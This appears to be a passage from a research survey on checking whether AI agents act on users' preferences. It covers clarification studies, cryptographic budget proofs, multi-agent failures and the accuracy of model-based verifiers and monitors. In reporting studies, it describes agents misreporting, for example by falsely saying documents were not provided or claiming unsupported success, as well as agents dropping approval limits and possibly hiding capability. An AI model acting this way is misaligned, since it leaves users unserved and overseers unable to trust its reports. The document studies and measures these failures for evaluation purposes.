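The number of queries a tester needs depends on what it can ask. If the tester can read the agent's weights, one query is enough. If it can only learn the reward for individual situations, it needs at most k queries. If it can only ask what the agent would do in a given situation, it can't establish exact alignment, because the agent might choose differently the next time. For that case, Brown and colleagues define an approximate version, in which an agent is ε-aligned if it never does more than ε worse than the user's best policy. The goal is then to find the smallest test that keeps false acceptances and false alarms below chosen rates. A tolerance also changes verdicts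 on single bookings. If each traveller accepts anything within $100 of her best flight, flight C is acceptable to all three.

In a small simulated grid, two comparisons were enough to verify any agent that met the assumptions. In a driving simulation, the researchers asked a simulated person up to 100 comparison questions and built tests from the answers. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A test built from real people's answers in a pilot was 72% accurate. The pilot was small, but the drop is plausible because real people, unlike the simulated person, may not answer from a fixed reward function.

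The proofs assume that the agent maximises a reward built from features it shares with the user, and that its answers reflect how it will act. Language-model agents don't clearly satisfy either condition. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 540 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task called for action and the other for a question or a changed requirement. The model got both right in 76.67% of pairs, and in 98.33% when the researchers spelled out what an answer had to contain without changing the tasks. If answer instructions can change decisions this much, passing under one set of instructions is limited evidence of how an agent will behave under another.

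Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify an agent across infinitely many environments with the same situations and rewards. But the tester must build a test environment for each query and read the agent's complete policy in it, which nobody can do for an agent that books travel on the open web.

### How agents handle unclear requests

Recent experiments show both too little asking and too much, depending on what is missing and how easily the agent can ask.

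An agent should often check the available information before asking the user. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent may act only if it has dealt with every assumption behind the action, by seeing that the assumption holds, getting the user's answer, or disclosing the doubt while the user can still undo the action. They tested this with requests such as cancelling a flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations carry that name. Across 36 earlier agents and 16 tasks of this type, agents acted in 80% of runs when only one record matched. When two matched, they acted in 20% of runs if the search listed both, but in 54% if it showed one and included the other only in the count of matches. The newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the second record and never acted.

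Good judgement doesn't help an agent if its search results don't show that a request is ambiguous. When the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of a second, the newest models acted without asking in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether there is one record or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases. It can avoid this mistake when there are two only by asking every time. A verifier that sees only the same search results can't tell the cases apart either.

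A better lookup tool can help an agent find the right customer when the user's details match more than one. One study added a second customer with the same name and postcode to the retail tasks of τ-bench. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. With a lookup that also checked the street address, task completion stayed close to its level with only one matching customer, as long as the user knew the address and gave it truthfully.

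Agents that act despite a doubt tell the user about it afterwards less often than they should. When the researchers made the action reversible, 12 of the 13 agents in that test still acted on a record after seeing a count of two. Eleven of those 12 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

Unstated constraints are harder to notice than unstated goals. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and either removed parts of the goal, context or constraints or made them ambiguous. It tested five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs, and judged every result against the full original task.

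| What the agent was told | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both | Both, if agents got the answers they asked for (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When a constraint was missing, agents finished the job and rarely asked for clarification. They have more reason to ask when a goal is missing, because that tends to stop the work. The estimate in the last column replaces the result of each run in which the agent asked for clarification with the average result for the same model and harness under full information, so it assumes that the user's reply would supply everything missing.

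Huang and colleagues held agents to rules they never received, which makes sense for measuring how much harm an omitted constraint does, but the 0% doesn't show that the agents were at fault. If a user never said that a file was off limits, and nothing else suggested it, then both "may open it" and "may not open it" are admissible, and a verifier with the same information should return "undetermined". A user who wants a definite verdict has to state the constraint.

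Other experiments found agents asking too readily. On the 4,320 main tasks in the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.57% of the time, and 303 of its 321 errors came on tasks where it should have acted without asking. The set-up probably explains much of the difference from *AM-Bench*. Li and colleagues offered "ask" as one of a few listed answers to a self-contained puzzle, whereas the agents in *AM-Bench* had to interrupt their own work to ask. The two studies also used different models. The harness can also affect how often agents ask. In *AM-Bench*, the average rate of requests was 26.6% in one harness and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three.

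Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much agents gain from asking questions. They removed necessary details from tasks that models could already do and let agents question a simulated user. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on all of them with full instructions, on 47% with details missing, and on 78% when it could ask (counting a success in any of three attempts). GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking, although GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs, compared with 73% for Sonnet, and asked more questions each time. These models are now old, but their equal gains show why the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how careful it is.

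The same study shows diminishing returns from asking more questions. When the instructions described the user as a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions and its score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. When they described the user as sitting beside the agent and ready to help, it asked 266 questions and the score rose by 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the first 124. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more, partly because the answers added irrelevant material.

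A verifier should therefore score how well an agent decides whether to ask for clarification, on both clear and unclear requests. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to clarify. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including clear ones. Other methods in the comparison asked about as often but were much less accurate in deciding when to ask.

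### Preferences the user has not formed

Some users can't state a preference when asked. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features. All 25 needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before they could state a preference. Participants gave a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

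The researchers then built simulated shoppers who form preferences in this way and tested five models as shopping assistants for clothes, films and books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences from the start. When the shopper still had to form some of them, it and the shopper chose the right item only 27.6% of the time after up to five turns of conversation. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three areas. The assistants asked many questions and showed examples, but almost never explained a technical feature.

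*AcCoRD* (2026) found a similar weakness in travel and shopping tasks. Some of its simulated users formed a preference only after the agent mentioned a relevant fact, for example that a flight includes a meal. In the shopping tasks, agents averaged roughly 0.7 to 0.8 out of 1 on preferences that users already held but had not stated. They scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on preferences that depended on new information. Instructing agents to reason about their uncertainty did not consistently improve their performance. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the scores are probably out of date.

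Unformed preferences are a deeper problem for a verifier, because the agent helps form the preferences it will be judged against. An agent that shows a customer only expensive flights, or praises refundable fares at length, can lead her to want what it was going to sell her anyway. The final booking will then match her stated wishes, so her approval isn't enough to show that the agent treated her fairly. To detect this kind of influence, a verifier needs a trace of which options the agent showed and how it described them, and a standard for fair presentation.

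### Claims that can be hidden but not faked

A user may know what she wants but refuse to say. The verifier then has to rely on whatever she or her agent is willing to show. Economists who study mechanism design, the design of rules for people with private information, use the term partial verification for situations in which some claims can be made only by people for whom they are true.

A customer whose insurance covers cancellation for illness can choose whether to show a doctor's letter, but she can't show a genuine one if she doesn't have it. Showing the letter therefore establishes that she qualifies, but not showing one establishes very little, since she may just value her privacy.

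Let M(t) be the set of claims that a person of type t can support. A supported claim m shows only that her type is one of those with m in M(t). If her type is the amount of money she has, she can support a claim to any amount up to t, for instance by depositing it. A $500 deposit proves that she has at least $500, but it doesn't show whether she has $5,000 or would be willing to spend $500 on a flight.

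The same asymmetry applies to AI agents. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, takes it from work by Bergemann, Koh and Morris. An agent can pretend to be less capable than it is, but it can't display a capability it doesn't have. Solving a hard task under controlled conditions therefore shows that the agent can do it, while a failure may mean that it is unable or that it is holding back. Tian distinguishes this kind of verification, which limits what an agent can successfully claim, from monitoring, which produces evidence about what it does.

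Preferences don't have even this one-sided protection. A buyer can overstate or understate her limit, and an agent can describe values it doesn't act on. This weakens any test that relies on answers, including Brown and colleagues' comparisons, unless something else gives the agent a reason to answer truthfully.

When a user withholds information needed for a check, the verifier should report that it could not decide. *Operational Identity* (2026) states this explicitly in its proposal for auditing the rules that computer systems use to treat two records as the same thing. Privacy and access limits often lead to a verdict of "indeterminate", and an auditor who counted that as a pass would make a system that nobody can examine look compliant.

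### Proving that a purchase respected a hidden limit

Cryptography can be used to check compliance with some precise preferences without disclosing private information. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Scaling Trust* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, gives the example of a patient who lets a researcher verify something about her health record without handing it over.

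Suppose a traveller will pay at most $500 and wants to hide this from both the airline and the verifier. Before her agent starts to bargain, she publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the limit so that nobody can change it later. A plain fingerprint would not keep the secret, because anyone could compute the fingerprints of all amounts up to $10,000 and look for the match. The commitment therefore mixes in a secret random number. One standard form is

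`C = g^L · q^u`

where L is the limit, u is the random number, and g and q are public values in a special arithmetic. C reveals nothing about L, and nobody can practically find a different limit that fits the same C.

The agent then buys a ticket for p = $420. Anyone can divide C by g^p to get

`C / g^p = g^(L − p) · q^u`

which is a commitment to the amount left under the limit, here $80. The agent must now prove that this hidden amount is not negative. It writes 80 in binary, padded to a fixed length, and commits to each digit separately. It then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits add up to the hidden amount. A sum of this kind can't be below zero, so the price was within the limit. The verifier learns that L is at least $420 and nothing more.

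The same approach could in principle cover a choice between flights. The agent could commit to the value of an hour and of a refund option, then prove that these values satisfy the inequalities that make flight A the best choice. Such proofs can take a lot of computation to produce, and ARIA considers this kind of cryptography still impractical for many uses.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the price was below the committed limit, not that this was the traveller's real limit. If the provider made the commitment for her, it could have chosen $10,000, so she needs to sign it herself. The proof also doesn't verify the price, so someone must confirm that $420 was the full amount charged, including fees. Each purchase reveals a little more about the limit. If the agent accepts $490 and turns down $510, the airline can guess that the limit is between them. The agent has to know the limit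 to act on it, so also hiding it from the provider requires running the agent on the traveller's own device or on secure hardware.

Staying within a budget is only a small part of what a traveller wants. Flight B costs $420 and would pass a budget check, although it is the worst of flights A, B and C for the traveller with uncertain plans. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* distinguishes formal questions, such as whether an action stays under budget, from the question of whether it does what the user wanted. It argues that the second has no formal definition to check against, and criticises Mastercard and Google for calling a standard "Verifiable Intent". It recommends that systems report an estimate of how well an action matches the user's wishes, along with their confidence.

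### Cooperating agents with private information

Private information causes failures even when nobody has a reason to deceive. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, each with its own documents and permissions. Of the 488 scenarios, 374 were cooperative. For example, lawyers' agents had to assemble a document from files that each held separately. The agents could find one another in a directory and exchange messages.

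Many agents never contacted the others, and whether they did depended mainly on whether their instructions named the documents the others held. In one antitrust case, the lead agent reported that an expert's report had not been provided, although another agent in the directory had it and would have received a request if one had been sent. Lead agents also filed their final work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

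When agents did communicate, they took each other's factual claims on trust. The researchers found no run in which an agent checked another's claim against a source. In one case, an agent whose browser tool was off wrongly said that it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages another way. The other agents accepted this, and none tried to reach the web again. Agents also changed instructions as they passed them on, sometimes dropping price ceilings and approval requirements. A user's limit can therefore be clear to her own agent but never reach the agent that makes the purchase.

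A team of agents can deliver a correct document even after one agent has ignored its instructions or revealed something confidential, so a verifier that scores only the finished product will miss many of these failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore judged each agent separately, against the interests of the party it represented. They needed logs from every agent's own environment to do this, because a false "not provided" looks the same from outside whether the agent failed to ask or lied. In real use, those logs would belong to different organisations, some of which would have good reasons not to share them.

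## How accurately do AI verifiers judge what an agent did?

A verifier can reach the wrong verdict even with a clear standard and a complete record. Most published verifiers work in one of three ways: a program compares the final state of a system with the state it should be in, a language model reads the trace and gives an opinion, or a language model scores the trace against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

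### What each kind of verdict can detect

*τ-bench* uses a final-state check, in which a program compares the database at the end of a conversation with a goal state that people wrote in advance. The check takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and isn't affected by anything the agent says. But it can't detect a skipped step if the final state is still correct, and an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing, as the Veritas study also found. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

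A model that reads the trace can also check the steps. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much this helps on a simulated refund desk. A script handled every case correctly, and a program then inserted one error into a copy of a correct run, so the right verdict on every run was known. One verifier applied eight fixed rules to the trace. Another was Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, which read only the customer's request and the final reply. In a third test, the same model read every step and was told to check each one. The table shows how many runs each verifier flagged. The final-state column follows from the design, because Mohammadi recorded whether each error changed the refund or escalation.

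| Inserted error (50 runs each) | Final-state check | Eight rules | Model, reply only | Model, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | 0 | 0 | same as clean runs | 50 |
| Looked up the policy for an invented product | 0 | 50 | same as clean runs | 50 |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | 25 | 50 | same as clean runs | 50 |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | 50 | 50 | same as clean runs | 50 |
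| Stopped before acting | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 0 | 0 | 25 | 9 |
| No error (100 runs) | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |

The model that read only the reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged 33% of the clean ones. Four of the six errors left the reply unchanged, so the model could not tell those runs from their clean originals. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. For example, Llama 3.1 8B, an even smaller model, flagged 99% of the faulty runs when instructed to check each step, but it also flagged every clean run.

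False alarms matter more in real use, where most runs are fine. If 5% of runs were faulty, about nine in ten flags from the model that checked only the reply would be false alarms. The model that checked each step raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, and with 5% of runs faulty, nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

Reading every step did not help Qwen2.5-14B catch the invented promises, most of which it missed. The model is old and small, and a current one would probably catch more. But a stronger model would not help the reply-only verifier catch errors that don't appear in the reply.

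An agent's trace can also contain too little information for a verifier to judge the outcome. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, replayed 45 runs in which agents had configured network routers. Thirty-two runs produced the intended network. A verifier given only the commands and their immediate results approved none of the 32, because a router can accept a command without the change taking effect across the network. A verifier that also queried the routers afterwards judged all 45 runs correctly.

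A rubric guides what a model judge looks for, and so also limits what it reports. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a coffee brand's deployed ordering agent using generated conversations. A model judge scored intent, brand voice and personalisation, but the automatic gate did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded condition. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge had detected many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about errors in the cart or the order confirmation, but the rubric had no criterion for either, and the judge scored 113 of them under brand voice.

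### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Microsoft's Universal Verifier is one of the most carefully documented rubric-based verifiers. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built it for agents that use websites by clicking and typing, whose traces include a screenshot after each action. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, before it has any information about the run. In earlier versions, one call wrote and scored the rubric together, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
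2. The model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and keeps the most relevant few for each. This avoids both overloading the model with images and missing an important one in the middle of a long run.
3. It scores the rubric twice, first from the record of actions and then with the screenshots. If the agent reports something that the screenshots contradict, the screenshots decide.
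4. It searches the run for side effects that nobody requested. In one case, a user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart.
5. It decides separately whether the user's goal was achieved.

The rubric score measures the agent's conduct as points earned divided by points available, counting only the criteria that apply. One task asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or for a statement that no such flight existed. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that there were flights, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, for a score of 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the last criterion would not have applied and the same work would have scored 9/9.

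An agent's conduct and the outcome of its task can differ. For example, an agent asked to buy a product might find the right one, reach a login page it has no password for, and report this clearly. It gets full marks for conduct, but the outcome is a failure because the user doesn't have the product. A single score would either penalise the agent for the login page or count the purchase as made.

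Small flaws in a rubric can reverse a verdict. In one task, an agent had to find a concert and songs by its performers. An early rubric also required ticket prices and web links, which the user had not requested, and the agent failed with a score of 5 out of 9. When the rubric covered only the request, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics.

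### How often it is right

To test the verifier, the researchers built CUAVerifierBench, a set of runs with human verdicts on both conduct and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small web agent. The table compares the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts with those of the judges from two earlier projects, WebVoyager and WebJudge.

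| Verifier and model | False acceptances (140 / 106 runs) | Good runs rejected (140 / 106 runs) | Cohen's kappa (140 / 106 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o (original) | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini (original) | 0.22 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.12 | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.58 |

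The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. Part of its advantage comes from using a newer model. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager judge, without changing the judge's design, cut its false acceptance rate on the 140 runs from 45% to 10%. But the upgraded judge rejected 44% of successful runs, so the Universal Verifier's design also seems to help.

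A company can partly choose the balance between rejecting good runs and passing bad ones. When GPT-5.1 scored the same rubrics on the 140 runs, it rejected only 14% of good runs but passed 12% of bad ones. A company might prefer GPT-5.1's error rates for restaurant searches and the stricter scoring for payments.

Cohen's kappa, which the Veritas study also used, measures how much two verifiers agree beyond what chance would produce. The published rates for the 140 runs imply roughly these counts:

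| | Verifier passed | Verifier rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judged it a success | 55 | 26 | 81 |
| People judged it a failure | 1 | 58 | 59 |
| Total | 56 | 84 | 140 |

The verifier and the people agreed on 55 + 58 = 113 runs, or 80.7%. The people passed 57.9% of runs and the verifier 40%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a run 23.1% of the time and both would reject it 25.3% of the time. Agreement by chance would therefore be 48.4%, and

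`κ = (0.807 − 0.484) / (1 − 0.484) ≈ 0.63`

which matches the reported 0.64 apart from rounding.

Kappa is more informative than plain accuracy when most runs have the same correct verdict. Only about 17 of the 106 Browserbase runs counted as successes, so a program that rejected every run would have a kappa of zero but an accuracy of 84%, close to the Universal Verifier's 88%. Because so few runs succeeded, "31% of good runs rejected" refers to only five or six runs.

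Kappa does not show which kind of error a verifier makes. The verifier in the table rejected 26 good runs and passed one failed run. If those two numbers were swapped, kappa would still be 0.63, but an airline would much rather use the verifier in the table to approve refunds.

### Agreement with people, and what a reasonable user would forgive

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Kappa was between 0.53 and 0.57 among the Browserbase annotators, and 0.58 between the verifier and the annotators' combined verdicts.

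The 0.58 comes from labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Against the labels they had given before seeing either, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful. The annotators' kappa with each other on those earlier labels was 0.57. The 140 runs don't provide an independent test either, because the researchers used them to develop the verifier. The most independent figure available is therefore 0.39, which is clearly below human agreement.

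It may still understate the verifier's accuracy. After reading the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. Some changes corrected real mistakes. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator trusted the agent because its search filters were right, until the verifier identified a cheaper car in the same results. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the study can't separate the two effects. In a fairer test, new annotators would settle the disputed runs without being told which verdict came from the verifier.

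Even if a verifier agreed with people as often as people agree with each other, it could still be less reliable than a person, because it may repeat the same mistake on every similar run. Two people often make different mistakes, so a second person's opinion helps.

Some disagreements arise because people want different things, not because anyone made a mistake. The Universal Verifier judges outcomes by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, so its designers had to assume what such a user would forgive. They assumed that someone who asks for a table through one booking site will accept another unless they say otherwise, and that users won't mind $5.95 rounded to $6, but that nobody will forgive an unrequested warranty or an invented fact.

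These assumptions are sensible, but they replace the set of admissible preferences with those of one imagined person. A diner with credit on the first site would count the other booking as a failure. The verifier gives a yes-or-no verdict on the outcome, so it can't report that the answer depends on the diner. The in-house experts followed the same guidelines when they labelled the 140 runs, so their agreement with the verifier partly reflects shared assumptions.

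Other researchers define success differently. An expert on the Microsoft team reviewed 30 runs that human experts had marked as successes in AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection, and judged 8 of them failures under the team's own guidelines. A verifier that matched one set of labels perfectly would disagree with the other on about a quarter of those runs.

### Sauron: no verdict without checked evidence

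Agents often report success, and model judges often accept those reports. *OmniStepBench* (2026) used a second model to audit favourable scores from its main judge and found 143 that the evidence did not support, often because the judge had mistaken plausible text for completed work.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier called Sauron, designed to prevent this. It starts from an existing human-written rubric. A model runs small searches over the trace and the final state, and proposes factual claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate step retrieves the source and tests the claim. A program compares exact values, and another model call checks claims that need interpretation, seeing only the claim and the cited passage. A final step accepts a verdict only if checked claims support it, and saves those claims as a receipt.

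In one example, an agent's spending report gave the user's Amazon total as $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. The reported figure was plausible and the lookup was correct, so a verifier had to compare the report with the trace to find the error. Sauron did this and marked the criterion as unmet.

The main test covered 100 runs by a personal assistant, with 2,586 criteria that human annotators had judged without help from Sauron. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of the criteria it marked as unmet were in fact unmet. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, was 0.96, compared with 0.65 for a reply-only verifier, which read only the agent's final response. In a second test, on 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. The reply-only verifier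 detected 51% and raised false alarms on 68%. When that verifier was given the whole trace, it detected 84% and raised false alarms on 13%.

Access to the trace improved Sauron's F1 score more than checking claims did. The score fell by 0.15 without the trace, measured on a smaller set of criteria. Removing all claim checks lowered the score by 0.03 and the cost by 40%. The full system cost about $3 per run, so a company could reasonably skip the claim checks for low-stakes work.

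These scores are not comparable with the Universal Verifier's, because Sauron judges single criteria that somebody else wrote. Small error rates also add up over a run. Sauron disagreed with the human verdict on 65 criteria, or 2.5%, but each run had about 26 criteria. If the errors were spread randomly, nearly half of the runs would contain at least one error.

The researchers read all 65 cases. In 62 of them, the dispute was over how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. Sauron usually applied the criterion more strictly, for example by marking it unmet because of one subclause when people thought the agent had met it overall. Better evidence can't settle disputes about what a criterion means, but clearer wording might.

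All 100 runs came from one agent in one kind of work, and the researchers wrote the inserted faults themselves. When Sauron runs out of budget before it finds enough evidence, it marks the criterion as unmet but adds a note that evidence is missing. Users of its results should keep that note, since a missing record doesn't prove misconduct.

### The altered evidence files

Zhang, Huang and Qiu tested whether models notice problems in the evidence itself. They took six evidence files from successful router configurations and made four altered copies of each. One copy had an outdated snapshot, another had output from a command that the file didn't list, a third had an observation that a later one contradicted, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw device output. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each assessed every file three times.

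Both models accepted all 24 altered files, every time. A rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six clean ones.

This comparison favours the rules, because the researchers wrote that checker for exactly these four defects. The system's ordinary rules also passed all 24 files, since nobody had written rules for those defects, so the experiment doesn't show that rules are generally better at finding problems. It does show that two fairly small models missed problems visible in the text, and that consistent answers from one model, or agreement between two, are weak evidence that a file is sound. The experiment didn't include current frontier models, which might do better.

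### What happens in an unfamiliar domain

A company that buys a verifier usually wants to use it on kinds of work its designers never tested it on. Several studies partly measure how well verifiers perform on such work.

Training improves a verifier within its own domain, but the gains carry over unevenly to others. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), an untrained Qwen3 model accepted almost every coding run it judged, including the failures. Training raised its accuracy to 78%. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) trained a small verifier on agents' decisions in a simulated market for internet memes. The verifier was 97.5% accurate there and 78% accurate on an outside collection of hateful memes, where untrained frontier models scored 50% to 56%. The outside test also changed the task from judging agents' decisions to judging images, so the drop is not purely an effect of the domain.

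A verifier's accuracy also depends on how it is trained. *VerifyMAS* (2026) trained models to find the cause of failures in teams of agents, then tested them on an unseen benchmark. A model trained to name the cause directly did worse than the same model without training, while one trained to check proposed explanations improved. *TrajAD* (2026) comes closest to directly testing a verifier in a new domain. It trained a verifier on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, then tested it on tasks where agents act in a physical setting. The verifier detected faulty runs better than an untrained model did, but its ability to find the faulty step was more sensitive to the change of domain.

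*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applied one verifier to coding, robotics and medical tasks without retraining it. The paper scored the verifier on whether it picked a good run from several attempts at the same task. This ability transfers between domains more easily than pass-or-fail judgment, because a verifier that is far too lenient can still rank the best attempt first.

Error rates can shift a lot even within one domain. The WebVoyager judge passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs on its own benchmark, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. Since the first is too lenient and the second too strict, the true success rate is probably somewhere between. Statisticians have a standard correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

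`θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)`

Here θ is the estimated true success rate, p is the share of runs the verifier passes, s is the share of good runs it passes, and t is the share of bad runs it rejects. With p = 0.379, θ is 55% using the Universal Verifier's error rates from the 140 in-house runs and 49% using those from the 106 Browserbase runs. If the error rates are instead based on the labels annotators gave the same 106 runs before seeing the verifier's verdicts, θ is almost 100%, which is hard to believe when even the lenient judge passed only three quarters. The samples are small, but even for the same agent on web tasks, the correction isn't stable enough to use.

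Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, explain why. The formula works only if the verifier's error rates are the same on the new runs as on the runs used to measure them, and those rates vary with the kind of run. They cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, which they did not repeat, in which three model judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Suppose a judge passes 88% of good short runs and 36% of good long ones, and rejects 90% of bad runs of either length. If its error rates are measured on short runs and it then judges an agent that succeeds in 60% of long tasks, the formula will give a corrected success rate of 20%. Long runs may also be harder in other ways, so length itself may not be the cause.

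The researchers propose having people label a random sample of each new agent's own runs. A statistical model predicts the human verdict on every run from the judge's verdict and the run's features, and the researchers then use the sampled labels to correct the average error of those predictions. In simulations with 48 types of run, labelling 12% of the target runs kept the average error at about 2 percentage points, compared with 19 points when they corrected with 600 labels from other runs. The method needs accurate human labels, and the researchers have not yet tried it on real agents with live model judges.

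Nobody seems to have run a finished verifier, such as Sauron or the Universal Verifier, unchanged in a domain very different from the one it was built for, such as banking, and compared its verdicts with those of people who hadn't seen the verifier's. Until someone does, a verifier's published accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will perform in such a domain.

### Which questions suit rules, and which need judgement

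Running fixed checks is more reliable than asking a model to judge when somebody can state the violation exactly and the record contains the facts that decide it. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript of each run and the source code of the fixed checks. The model still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the checks caught, and it sometimes excused the agent's behaviour. When the server's logs were added, the model missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

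But an exact rule can also be too strict. Mohammadi's eight rules missed every run in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy. Adding a rule that required a fixed sequence of steps caught all 50 of those runs and raised no false alarms on the scripted clean runs. On runs by a real agent, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 that the original rules had passed, because a real agent doesn't always follow the script's order. A new rule is worth testing on ordinary good runs before it blocks anything.

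Subjective policies require judgement because the verdict depends on meaning. At the airline, a program can check whether the refund went to the right card, but it can't easily check whether a reply promised something the airline doesn't offer, or whether a different flight still served the customer's purpose. Model judges can answer such questions, but they make the errors described above, and people disagree about some of the answers.

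Many verdicts need both a model's judgement and a deterministic check. FormalJudge, for example, uses a model to establish facts and a solver to combine them. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses fixed checks where the tool's arguments, its results or the changed state settle the question, and a model where the request or the action needs interpretation. If the model can't resolve a case and no violation has been found, the run counts as neither safe nor unsafe.

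The division of work can change over time. Once reviewers at the coffee brand had found that its agent mishandled order confirmations, the company could write a rule for the clear cases and connect it to the gate. The model would then be needed for fewer questions, and reviewers could check a random sample of the runs it had passed to catch false acceptances that would otherwise go unnoticed.

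## Does blocking forbidden actions lead to tasks done properly?

Once a company has written a rule for the clear cases, the harness can apply it before the agent acts. When the airline's agent writes a call to `cancel_reservation`, the harness holds the call while a checker adds it to the trace so far and evaluates the rules on the result. The harness then runs the call, refuses it, or asks the agent for a different one. If the fare doesn't allow a cancellation, no improper refund goes out, so nobody has to recover money or pay compensation later.

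Stopping the refund doesn't mean the customer gets what she is entitled to. The agent might then explain the rule and offer a permitted change, but it might also give up or break a different rule that nobody is checking.

Many checks at this stage look only at the proposed call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) instead applies rules about whole traces to recorded runs from existing benchmarks, and concludes that such rules need reliable records of where each piece of data came from. Recorded runs can show which calls a check would have stopped, but not what the agent would have done next, so testing whether blocking leads to tasks done properly requires live agents.

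### Checking a fixed workflow in advance

Some agents follow a workflow that developers define in advance as a graph, whose nodes are steps and whose arrows point to the possible next steps. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts these graphs from four agent frameworks and tests them before deployment, using six structural checks and a language for writing rules about the order of steps. The tests take less than a second for graphs of 5,000 nodes and add no delay when the agent runs. A developer can, for example, verify once that every path to a refund goes through an eligibility check.

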